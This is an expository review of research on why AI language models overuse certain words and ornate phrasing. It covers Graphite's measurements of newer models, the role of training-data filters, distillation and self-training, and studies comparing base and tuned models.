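- A "tell" is a word, a short phrase or a pattern with gaps that a model uses at least twice as often as the human writers. It must also be common enough to pass a minimum frequency.
- The divergence score compares a model's word frequencies with the human ones, and a lower score means a closer match.
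- The "mannered-prose" score measures metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement. Claude Opus 5 read articles on 1,000 of the topics and rated them from 0 to 100.

The well-known habits have declined. Graphite tracked 11 of them, including words such as "delve", and found that their average strength fell by 21 to 50% between older and newer models, depending on the model family. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses such habits 29% less often than the human writers. Some models have almost stopped using em dashes. Claude Opus 5 used about three per thousand words, similar to the human rate, but Opus 5.5 uses about one per 67,000 words. Astra's rate is 88% below the human rate.

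The other two scores don't show a general move toward human writing. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, an article for the news site VentureBeat, gives the figures:

| Articles by | Divergence from human word use | Mannered-prose score |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
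| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |

Claude's score for mannered prose rose by 19% from Opus 4 to Opus 5, reaching 2.5 times the human score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as high as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 scored 37% lower than Opus 5, but still 1.6 times the human score.

Astra's word frequencies differ more from those of human writing than do those of the other two models in the table. Its divergence is 8% higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also higher than that of the much older GPT-4.1. But its prose is the least mannered of the three, with a score only 1.2 times the human score.

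The mannered-prose score comes closest to measuring ornate phrasing, but it depends on the judgement of one model, Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested. Opus 5 could be lenient toward its own style or unusually good at spotting it. It gave its own articles the highest of the four scores in the table, so there is no obvious sign of leniency. All the averages are near the bottom of the scale, so "2.5 times the human score" means a difference of ten points out of 100.

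For *How to spot AI writing* (July 2026), The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its own articles from summaries, then compared the results with other newspapers and popular novels. The models no longer overused "delve", and "tapestry" had become less common. But they still used more nominalizations and words with Latin endings than the human writers, especially in Gemini's and Claude's articles. They also favored long words such as "significant" and "consequences".

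The Economist concluded that model prose was becoming more human with every update, whereas Graphite found the opposite for Astra's word use. These results needn't conflict, because the studies used different measures and OpenAI released Astra in September, after the magazine's study. The choice of human baseline also affects the comparison. The Economist found that Claude used more em dashes than human writers, while Graphite found that Opus 5 used about as many. Graphite's human articles came from the web, where writers may use the dash more freely than The Economist's do.

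### Overused words come and go

Graphite's count of tells in model text has fallen more slowly than readers might expect, given how well known the older tells are. It found 3,746 in Claude Opus 4, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. Astra has around 3,700, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the tells found in Sol and Astra appear in both.

Some of the changes between versions are large. Sol uses "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra uses "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, which uses "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Differences between developers are at least as striking, since 65% of the tells in the first Graphite study belong to a single model family. Claude tends toward superlatives and Gemini toward formal transitions like "furthermore", while Astra often qualifies or corrects a statement.

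Academic papers show a similar turnover. *Beyond Via* (2026) finds that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate". *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) finds that in Korean abstracts from 2018 to 2026, several overused words peaked in 2024 or 2025 and then declined, while others kept rising.

A word may decline in published text for reasons other than changes in the models. The Korean study picked out the words with the largest excess in 2024, and extreme values tend to fall back the next year by chance. Authors may also delete words they know readers associate with chatbots. The researchers therefore had models of different generations write text. Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, used the newly rising words at least as often as real abstracts from that year did, and used the declining ones far less. This supports the explanation that the models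 changed, though the test covered only five models and two styles of prompt. The generations differed in which words they added, but much less in how far they reduced plain vocabulary.

That last result suggests a distinction between particular words and the style they belong to. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined both in the full text of 14,262 papers from a human-computer interaction conference, going back to 1982. Words typical of chatbots spiked around 2024 and then faded. The papers' words had also been getting longer and their sentences harder to read, and these trends did not reverse.

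The trend toward denser prose began before chatbots were available, so they can't have started it, though Kosch and colleagues think they accelerated it. Human writing was therefore already moving toward the models' style, and anyone comparing papers from before and after ChatGPT would attribute to chatbots some changes that were already under way. Both Graphite and Reinhart and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing texts on the same topics or from the same openings.

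A list of overused words goes out of date within a year or two, so a study that used a 2024 list would underestimate how much people use chatbots in 2026. Nominalizations have lasted better as a sign of model text. Reinhart and colleagues found that 2024 models overused them, and Nieth and colleagues and The Economist found the same in later models.

### Is the prose ordinary but repeated too often?

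On another view, much of this prose is ordinary, and readers dislike it mainly because they see so much of it. According to a separate Graphite study that Druck cites, models now write half of the articles published online. Most human writers also have favorite phrases, and if one of them wrote that many articles, readers would soon tire of that writer's phrases, however plain they were.

Many of Graphite's tells fit this argument. Opus 5.5 uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers and "in practice" seven times as often. Both phrases are short and plain, and an editor would have no reason to remove either from a single article, but a reader who had seen them in hundreds of articles might find them irritating.

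Models also repeat themselves across texts. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that they rely on stock phrases where human writers vary their wording. In samples of about eight million words each, only 69% of the four-word sequences in the model text were distinct, compared with 89% in the human text. Nieth and colleagues found that model texts varied less than human ones in four of their five genres, all except conversation. A reader of many model texts would find them monotonous, even if each one were unobjectionable.

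An overuse ratio alone can't show how far model text differs from human text, because it pools all the texts. A model that writes "tapestry" once in each of six articles has the same ratio as one that writes it six times in one article and never in the other five. A reader would have to see several of the first model's articles to notice the overuse, but the second model's repetition makes a single article badly written.

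Measurements of single texts are more useful for this question, and several suggest that repetition across texts isn't the whole problem. GPT-4o used four or five "-ing" clauses in a typical 500-word passage where a human author used one, and that difference doesn't depend on whether the reader has seen chatbot text before. The edited student essays have more adjectives than their own first drafts, however many other essays a reader has seen. Graphite's mannered-prose score is an average over articles, so repeating a phrase from one article to the next shouldn't raise it.

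By that score, the overexposure argument is much stronger for some models than others. Astra's articles are only slightly more mannered than human ones, so if readers find them irritating, repetition is a plausible reason. Opus 5 scored 2.5 times as high as the human writers, and overexposure can't explain that. None of these studies asked people unfamiliar with chatbots to judge single passages, which would test the argument more directly.

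## Do the overused words come from the training text?

A language model must learn its overused words from the training text, but something else seems to raise the rate of the best-known ones. Those words are rare in the kinds of human text that researchers have checked, so a model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would probably use them rarely too.

### The 21 words in other human text

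Juzek and Ward looked up their 21 words from PubMed in four collections that resemble what ChatGPT-3.5 might have been trained on. The table compares some of the rates per million words with those in the biomedical abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote.

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | PubMed abstracts | Preprint abstracts | News and transcripts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| advancements | 319 | 15.5 | 22.5 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
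| delves | 183 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163 | 6.2 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| realm | 10.7 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 1.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

The 21 words and four collections give 84 comparisons, and ChatGPT's rate is higher in 80 of them. The exceptions are "boasts" in the news collection and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" in the preprints.

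No mixture of these sources would match ChatGPT's rate for "delves". A word's rate in a mixture is the weighted average of its rates in the sources, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For "delves", the highest rate is in the preprint abstracts, and it is still far below ChatGPT's. Another source could raise the average, but if it supplied a tenth of the training text, it would need to contain "delves" about once every 550 words to bring the mixture up to ChatGPT's rate.

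This argument is strong for "delves" and weak for "realm", which ChatGPT used about as often as the preprints did. It also assumes that a model draws on all its training text equally. A model might instead learn "delves" from one kind of text, such as book blurbs, and carry it over into scientific abstracts. The word would then come from the training text, but its use in abstracts would still need an explanation.

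OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training text, so nobody outside the company can check how often the overused words appear in it. Juzek and Ward still suspect that training data somewhat influences word choice.

### Filters for "high-quality" text

Developers usually select web pages for training by scoring them with a quality filter, a small program trained to distinguish documents the developers consider good from other web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists Wikipedia, books, patents and peer-reviewed articles among the usual "high-quality" sources, and notes that the term has no clear definition. A filter based on such sources could favor formal prose.

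Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this by rebuilding the filter for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained their version to distinguish books, Wikipedia and popular online articles from random web pages, then applied it to 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. The filter gave slightly higher scores to impersonal writing. A piece with a first- or second-person pronoun scored about 5 percentage points lower than a comparable one without, while doubling a piece's length added 9 points. Topic had a larger effect, with a piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring 35 points higher than one about food.

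Newer filters often score pages for educational value instead. A large model rates sample pages from 0 to 5, and a smaller one learns to predict those ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information. Average scores on three filters rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. About 5 to 7% of the pages, depending on the filter, rose above a common cutoff of 3. These filters respond to presentation as well as content, but the experiment changed layout and wording together, so their effects can't be separated. Because a language model did the rewriting, the higher scores may also reflect features of machine text rather than of Wikipedia.

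Some developers use such features as a guide. The reference examples in *DataComp-LM* (2024) include instructions and question-and-answer text, and *GneissWeb* (2025) adds a filter trained partly on synthetic text. Filters like these could favor web pages that resemble a chatbot's answers.

Other definitions of quality allow plain prose. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) asked annotators to mark text as high quality if it was grammatical, coherent, fully punctuated and useful, so a clear recipe would qualify.

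Filtering could plausibly make a model's prose more formal or impersonal, but it's a poor explanation for "delves". Wikipedia contains the word about once in two million words, so selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia shouldn't make it common. A filter also can't make a word more common than it is in the pages the filter keeps.

A better test would train one model on formal text and another on informal text, then compare their wording. *Register Always Matters* (2025) comes close to this design. It trained small models on web text of a single register, or kind of writing, such as informational or persuasive text, but it studied the models' capabilities, not their word choice.

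### Sentence patterns in a public training set

The evidence that overused language comes from the training text is stronger for sentence patterns than for words. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B Instruct, a tuned model whose developers had published its training data. They replaced each word in its output with its part of speech and looked for recurring sequences. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern: article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun.

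When OLMo summarized film reviews, 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-word pattern, compared with 46% of summaries by people. The researchers then listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a 10-billion-token sample of the pretraining text. The list included 75% of OLMo's recurring patterns but only 34% of other sequences picked at random from its output. OLMo already predicted the recurring patterns more easily than other sequences after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, long before any tuning.

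Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because patterns common in one large body of English are likely to be common in another. The finding also concerns where the patterns came from, not how much more often the model repeats them than people who know the same patterns do.

The same kind of check is possible for words. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches the entire training data of three later OLMo models, about 3.2 billion documents for the largest. Counting "delves" in that data and in the models' answers would show whether the word is more frequent in the answers.

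### Example answers and distillation

A model learns wording as well as content from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning, and developers have used model-written examples for years. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), GPT-3 wrote instructions and answers, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 on them. Tülu 3's examples came mostly from models such as GPT-4o, so Tülu 3 may have learned GPT-4o's frequent "-ing" clauses from them.

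Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the strict sense, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) uses "imitation" for cases where an outsider has only the teacher's text. The practice is common, and according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), developers already train on the output of strong competing models.

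Several experiments have found that student models pick up the style of the teacher models whose output they are trained on. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained small models on the output of different teachers, then tried to identify each student's teacher from its writing. Shared word sequences were an unreliable clue, but the students' most common part-of-speech patterns matched those of their teachers. Grammatical patterns may therefore pass from teacher to student more consistently than particular phrases.

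Researchers disagree about how much the student learns besides style. The 2023 study of imitation concluded that small models copied ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. *Mind's Mirror* (2023) objects that its own distilled models learned more than style, since they improved on three benchmarks. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites later work by Lippmann and Yang, who found that copying the teacher's style accounts for much of a student's improvement. If so, developers can't easily remove the style without losing much of that improvement.

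Changing the training examples can also change the result in the other direction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had readers compare passages by expert writers with passages by models. When the models had only examples in the prompt to follow, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, by odds of six to eight to one. After the models were trained on copyrighted books, readers preferred their passages to the experts'. Reader preference doesn't directly measure ornate wording, but the change suggests that a chatbot's usual style isn't fixed.

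*SCAR* (2024) compared human and synthetic example answers and found that stylistic features such as connecting words, tone and sentence structure affect how well the tuned model performs. A more direct experiment would tune one model on plainly written examples and another on ornate versions with the same content, then count the ornate words each model produces.

Distillation can explain how one model's habits reach another, but not how the first model acquired them. It also doesn't make all models alike. Most of the tells in Graphite's first study were specific to a single model family, which would be surprising if distillation were simply spreading one style among developers.

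### Training a model on its own output

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, took this process to an extreme by repeatedly training a model on nothing but its own writing. The main experiment used GPT-2, a small base model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens each, and Liu trained it on them. The new version then wrote 3,000 texts for the next round. After ten rounds, the texts looked richer on several standard measures:

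| Measure | Original GPT-2 | After ten rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in characters | 4.91 | 6.15 | +25% |
| Average depth of sentence trees | 3.82 | 5.55 | +45% |
| Embedded clauses per sentence | 1.86 | 2.48 | +33% |
| Different words in every 100 | 89.2 | 98.0 | +10% |

A sentence tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "the roof leaked", "the" depends on "roof", which depends on "leaked". The depth of a tree is the length of its longest chain of links.

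Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency, hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%, and em dashes rose by 29%. Exclamation marks fell by 99%, question marks by 92%, parentheses by 57%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

Most of the standard measures are averages, so text can score higher on them while losing variety. Suppose a writer uses short questions, exclamations, lines of dialogue and long formal statements, then drops everything but the long statements. The average word gets longer and the average sentence gets deeper, even though the writer has learned nothing new, because the short sentences no longer pull the averages down. The count of different words per 100 can show that a passage rarely repeats a word, but not that a thousand passages all have the same structure.

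A higher score also doesn't mean better prose. One late sentence from GPT-2 contains the phrase "how quickly humans can adapt rapidly enough so it can become more dangerous". The sentence has the connecting words and hedges of an essay but makes little sense.

Liu argues that features that need the most nested grammar are the most likely to disappear. The rank correlation between a feature's grammatical depth and its rate of decline, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.54 across GPT-2 and four other small models. For GPT-2 alone it was 0.37, which could be due to chance. Results also varied a lot between models. In one, Pythia-1.4B, question marks rose by 44% and parentheses increased eightfold.

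Some of the losses are probably smaller than they look. Every text began with the opening of a statement, which made questions less likely, and the program that counted passives found only about a third of them. Liu also describes the late sentences as loose chains with little subordination, but the number of embedded clauses per sentence rose. That could be because the sentences got longer, even if such clauses became less frequent per word.

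A control experiment suggests that the model's own output caused the changes. Liu trained GPT-2 for the same number of rounds on fresh human web text, and the correlation was close to zero (0.04). One would expect little change, because that text closely resembled GPT-2's original training data, but the result does rule out repeated training alone as the cause.

This matters for ornate phrasing because nobody instructed GPT-2 to sound formal or graded it on formality. Its use of connecting words grew by an average of about 8.5% per round, which would be hard to notice in one round but more than doubled the rate after ten. When Liu restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, however, even the connecting words declined. Unlike Liu, developers also mix in human text, and their models are far larger. The experiment shows that training on model text can amplify a habit, but not how much this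 has happened in commercial chatbots.

### Machine-written text in new training data

Base models now learn from chatbots' writing even if their developers never use distillation, because so much chatbot text is on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025.

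Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August 2026, gives a lower figure of 10% for English-language pages. One reason is that Pew reported the share of pages that a single detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues used two detectors and corrected for their errors. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Pew's figure is over a third. That figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, and Pew found such dates on just 10 to 15% of pages.

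Pew also found that words typical of AI, such as "delve" and "testament", more than doubled in frequency on the web between January 2023 and January 2026, from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words. It is hard to attribute the whole increase to chatbots, because most of it came in the first six months, when the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose by only about one percentage point. If those extra pages were of average length, about 8% of their words would have to come from Pew's list to account for the early jump. A change in the kinds of pages in the sample seems a likelier cause.

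Machine-written pages make it harder to use a base model as a baseline. Suppose people use a word once per million words and chatbots use it 100 times per million. If chatbots wrote 24% of the training text, the word's rate in that text would be:

0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 100 = 24.8 per million

A base model that matched this text would use the word about 25 times as often as people do. If its tuned version used the word 100 times per million words, that would be only 4 times the base model's rate, so comparing the two models would miss most of the overuse.

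The share of machine-written text in any model's training data is unknown and could be much lower. Developers also use books, code and older web pages, and machine-written text is unevenly spread across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The base versions of Llama 3, released in 2024, were still close to human writers on most of the grammatical features that Reinhart and colleagues measured, so any effect of machine-written text on those features was probably small at that time.

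Lambert describes a similar problem in mathematics experiments, where models improved on benchmarks even though their training rewarded answers at random. The base models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had probably already seen very similar problems, so the later training appeared to teach them something they had already learned. With wording, the effect of tuning could instead be underestimated, because a base model that has already picked up chatbots' habits from the web leaves less for tuning to add than earlier models did. Base models trained before ChatGPT's release avoid this problem, but they are now at least four years old.

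## Does wording change when a base model is tuned?

Most comparisons find that tuning changes a model's wording. Tuned models use words such as "nuanced" and "underscore" many times as often as the base models they started from, and detection programs that catch nearly all tuned text miss most base text. One study of four pairs of models found no significant difference, but it had little chance of finding one. It is harder to tell which stage of tuning changes the wording.

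### What the comparison can show

A base model and its tuned version share the same design and pretraining, so if both continue the same text, any difference is most likely due to post-training. The comparison also takes little compute, because it doesn't require training a new model with one stage left out.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't separate the effects of different kinds of training. Meta's tuning of Llama 3.2, for example, included supervised fine-tuning, DPO, tool-use training and safety training. The two versions may also receive different prompts, as in Reinhart and colleagues' study, and an instruction may change the wording by itself.

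Base models also break down more often than tuned models, repeating a sentence endlessly or drifting into another document. Researchers therefore usually clean or filter the output, which keeps breakdowns out of the measurements but may make a base model look more like a human writer than it is.

### Scientific abstracts

For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward sampled 10,000 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and dropped the very short ones, which left 9,853. They gave the first half of each abstract to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with the same brief instruction to continue the article. GPT-4o then removed repeated sentences and any comments to the user from the continuations. The base model's continuations came to about 2.3 million words and the tuned model's to 2.2 million.

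The table shows some of the words with the largest percentage increases. Each entry includes all forms of the word.

| Word | Base model, per million | Tuned model, per million | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% |
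| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 | 1,477% |

The largest percentage increases are unstable because the base model rarely used those words. Its rate of 0.6 per million for "nuanced" is roughly one occurrence in about two million words. If it had written the word twice, the increase would have been about 4,100% instead of 8,343%. Of the 19 words that Juzek and Ward list, 14 have this same base rate. "Nuanced" clearly became more common, since the tuned model wrote it about 100 times. But "underscore" gives a more reliable ratio, because the base model used it about ten times and the tuned model well over 200 times.

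Some words on the list are noise. Juzek and Ward doubt that training on human preferences promoted "radar". "Theanine", a compound found in tea, is probably there because the tuned model kept repeating the word in a few abstracts about it. Such repetition can easily pass the chi-square test they used. "Firstly" and "secondly" aren't ornate, unlike "necessitate", which usually means "require".

The researchers also compared the tuned model's text with the second halves that the scientists had written. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of these significantly more often than the scientists did. So tuning did more than bring words that the base model had underused up to the scientists' rate.

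Juzek and Ward considered preference training the most likely cause, because nothing else in the tuning is known to make a model overuse words. This argument is weak on its own. Supervised fine-tuning is also a plausible cause, because student models pick up the style of their teachers' example answers. Juzek and Ward acknowledged that they needed more direct evidence, and then tested human raters.

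Juzek and Ward (2024) used a different method on an older pair, the base and chat versions of Llama 2. They gave both versions 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT-3.5's rewrites of them, instead of having the models write. They then measured per-word entropy, which is high when many next words have similar probabilities, and interpreted it as the model's surprise at the text.

| Text | Llama 2, base | Llama 2, chat |
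|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT's abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The base Llama model's entropy was about the same for human abstracts and ChatGPT's, while the chat model's was 16% lower for ChatGPT's. Meta's tuning therefore seems to have moved Llama toward the kind of text ChatGPT writes. Juzek and Ward caution that the overused words may not explain the lower entropy, since ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways.

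### Matched openings in five genres

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned models on scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news. Both versions of each model continued the same human-written openings. The researchers kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation and used a Claude model to screen out base text that had broken down.

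They first measured how much of each text repeats wording that people have already used. For each word in a text, a program finds the longest run of words starting there that also occurs in a large collection of public text from before 2023. The score is the average length of these runs:

overlap = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Here N is the number of words in the text. If a four-word text appears in full in the collection, its runs are 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long, and its score is 2.5. In all five genres, human text scored highest, followed by base text and then tuned text. The difference was weakest for opinion pieces.

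The human texts have an advantage on this measure because the collection may contain some of them or close copies. A base model could also score well by reproducing passages it had memorized. The score doesn't separate plain wording from ornate wording either, because overused ornate phrases raise it and plain sentences about something new lower it.

Detectors showed a much larger difference. Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human or machine-written, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models' texts. GPTZero, a competitor, flagged 84.5% of the tuned models' texts and 2.9% of the base models'. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag tuned text more often, and it was also unreliable on human text.

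This measure is partly circular, because a detector learns from examples what machine text looks like, and Pangram's examples seem to come from tuned models. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes training the detector on human documents and on model-written texts with matching content. For their benchmark, Emi and Spero made such texts by asking a model to write a title for a human essay and then an essay with that title, which a base model can't reliably do. All eight models in the benchmark were tuned. A detector trained this way might classify base-model text as human because it had no examples of such text.

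*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports results for a detector trained on human text and on text from eight versions of a model, including the base version. The detector was right on 97.33% of new texts from the base model and on all texts from the DPO version, so base text is not especially hard to tell from human text. With base text in the training data, the gap between base and tuned text shrinks from 89 percentage points to less than three. The dataset has only 600 texts, so a handful of them could account for the remaining gap.

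In 2024, Emi and Spero found that the detector Pangram caught at least 99.6% of texts from each of seven tuned models that were absent from its training data. The features it had learned from some tuned models therefore appear in others, and Anand and colleagues' base models mostly lack them. This is good evidence that tuning adds a recognizable style, but not that the style is ornate or that base models write like people.

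Anand and colleagues also traced part of the style to a single direction in the tuned models' activations, the numbers a model calculates internally as it produces text. Other studies of English, including the one by Reinhart and colleagues, also found that tuning moves models away from human style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, a base model came closest to human style overall.

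### Which stage of tuning changes the style?

To separate the effects of each tuning stage, researchers need a model whose developers have released every intermediate version, as the Allen Institute for AI has done with OLMo. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of OLMo 32B continue short stories: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and training with verifiable rewards. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from recruited writers who followed prompts, and 100 from StoryStar, a public website. Each model received the first 40, 60, 80 or 90% of a story and wrote five continuations.

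A program converted every sentence into 768 numbers that represent its style rather than its content. From these the researchers calculated how far each model's style was from the human continuations, using the maximum mean discrepancy, and how much the style varied from story to story. The results for *The New Yorker* were:

| Version | Distance from human style | Variation between stories (human = 1) |
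|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.25 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The distance grew with fine-tuning and again with DPO, then leveled off. Variation fell from six times the human amount to about half that amount. The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whatever it was continuing. Human stories from different sources were up to 0.61 apart, while the model's continuations of them were at most 0.01 apart.

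The first step in the table is hard to interpret because the prompt changed along with the model. The base model received only the story, while the tuned versions were also given an instruction to continue it in the same style. As a check, Li and colleagues added a plain-text version of the instruction to the base model's prompt. They recalculated the variation between stories for this check, so the figures differ somewhat from those above:

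| Source of stories | Base, story only | Base, with instruction | Fine-tuned | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Recruited writers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The instruction alone produced over 90% of the drop in variation between the base model and the fine-tuned one for *The New Yorker*, but it made little difference for the other two sources. The step from fine-tuning to DPO is better evidence of tuning's effect because both versions received the same instruction. Variation fell in that step for all three sources.

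The base model's high variation may also reflect erratic writing. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors. Some of the fall in variation after tuning could therefore be an improvement.

These measurements show that tuned fiction is more uniform, but not that it is more ornate. Li and colleagues also examined simple features like average word length and comma frequency. The final model's stories varied less than human ones on most of these, but that doesn't show whether its words were longer. The prose did become more subdued in one respect, as a program that labels emotions classed 45% of the final model's sentences as neutral, compared with 13% of the base model's and 29% of human-written ones.

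In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave that answer in 199 attempts. The word made up 14% of answers after supervised fine-tuning, 7% after DPO and 2% after the last stage. Parikh also asked 95 other questions, such as "Name a tree". Across all the questions, the share of OLMo's answers that matched the most popular answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% with fine-tuning, then barely changed.

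Part of that rise occurs because the base model has difficulty answering questions at all, so Parikh compared the probabilities it gave a few popular answers in each category. The base model ranked the most popular one first in 68% of categories, where chance would give 17%. Fine-tuning left the 68% unchanged but raised the top answer's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened preferences that the base model already had.

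The origin of "serendipity" is less clear. The word appears in only 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. But some of the examples include a simulated tool that returns random words, and the tool returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. A few examples that closely match a request might matter more than a word's overall frequency, though Parikh notes that this evidence is only a correlation.

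The census doesn't measure ornate phrasing either, because a one-word answer isn't prose and has no plainer equivalent. But the largest change in word choice came before preference training began, so it is harder to attribute every change to that training.

### Could the genre of the request explain the difference?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that tuning doesn't cause ornate phrasing. Mahapatra had 13 models write 1,000 texts each in response to 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. A program counted 24 features, including phrases like "delve into", punctuation marks, headers and lists. The table shows the average overuse ratio for the four pairs of base and tuned models, relative to a sample of training text.

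| Pair | Base model | Tuned model | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is significant. Mahapatra's main explanation is the genre of the request. Training text contains many genres, but people mostly ask chatbots to explain or analyze something. Formal explanations have more headers, lists and phrases like "in conclusion" than text in general, so even a model that matched human explanatory writing perfectly would have high ratios against a baseline of mixed genres. Lists raise the ratios further, because a model that has written one item is likely to write another.

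The conflicting ratios for "boasts" show that the point about the baseline is sound. Tuning can't be the only cause, though, because the model with the highest ratio for "delve into" in Mahapatra's results, 178, is a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta released it in 2024, so it may have learned the phrase from chatbot text on the web.

Another base model, Pythia 410M, was trained on a text collection that predates ChatGPT, and its average ratio on the same prompts was only 1.13. This weakens the genre explanation, because formal requests should have raised Pythia's ratios too, unless such a small model often failed to follow them.

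The significance test can't establish that tuning has no effect. An increase of 1,194% is not statistically significant because a few very large ratios dominate the average. The tuned OLMo model's ratio for headers is 2,097, which alone contributes 87 points to its average of 104.6. The ratio is so large because headers are very rare in the sample of OLMo's training text. They are about 800 times as common in the sample Mahapatra used for the other models, and the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 against that sample. In Mahapatra's analysis, headers, bullet points and numbered lists account for 98.4% of the variation in the overall score, so the test mostly reflects formatting rather than wording.

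Four pairs are also too few for a sign test, which looks only at how many pairs changed in the same direction. Even if all four agree, the p-value is 0.125. A few more pairs can help a lot. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compares eight pairs, and all eight tuned models repeated grammatical structures from the preceding text more often than their base versions did, which gives a p-value of 0.0078. However, that study concerns repeated grammar, not ornate wording, and its pairs come from only two developers.

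On a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of extreme ratios, Mahapatra's four pairs show a typical increase of about threefold, with a 95% confidence interval from a halving to a 17-fold increase. This interval is too wide to establish either a large effect or no effect. One pair is also mismatched, because it compares version 0.3 of Mistral's base model with version 0.2 of the tuned model.

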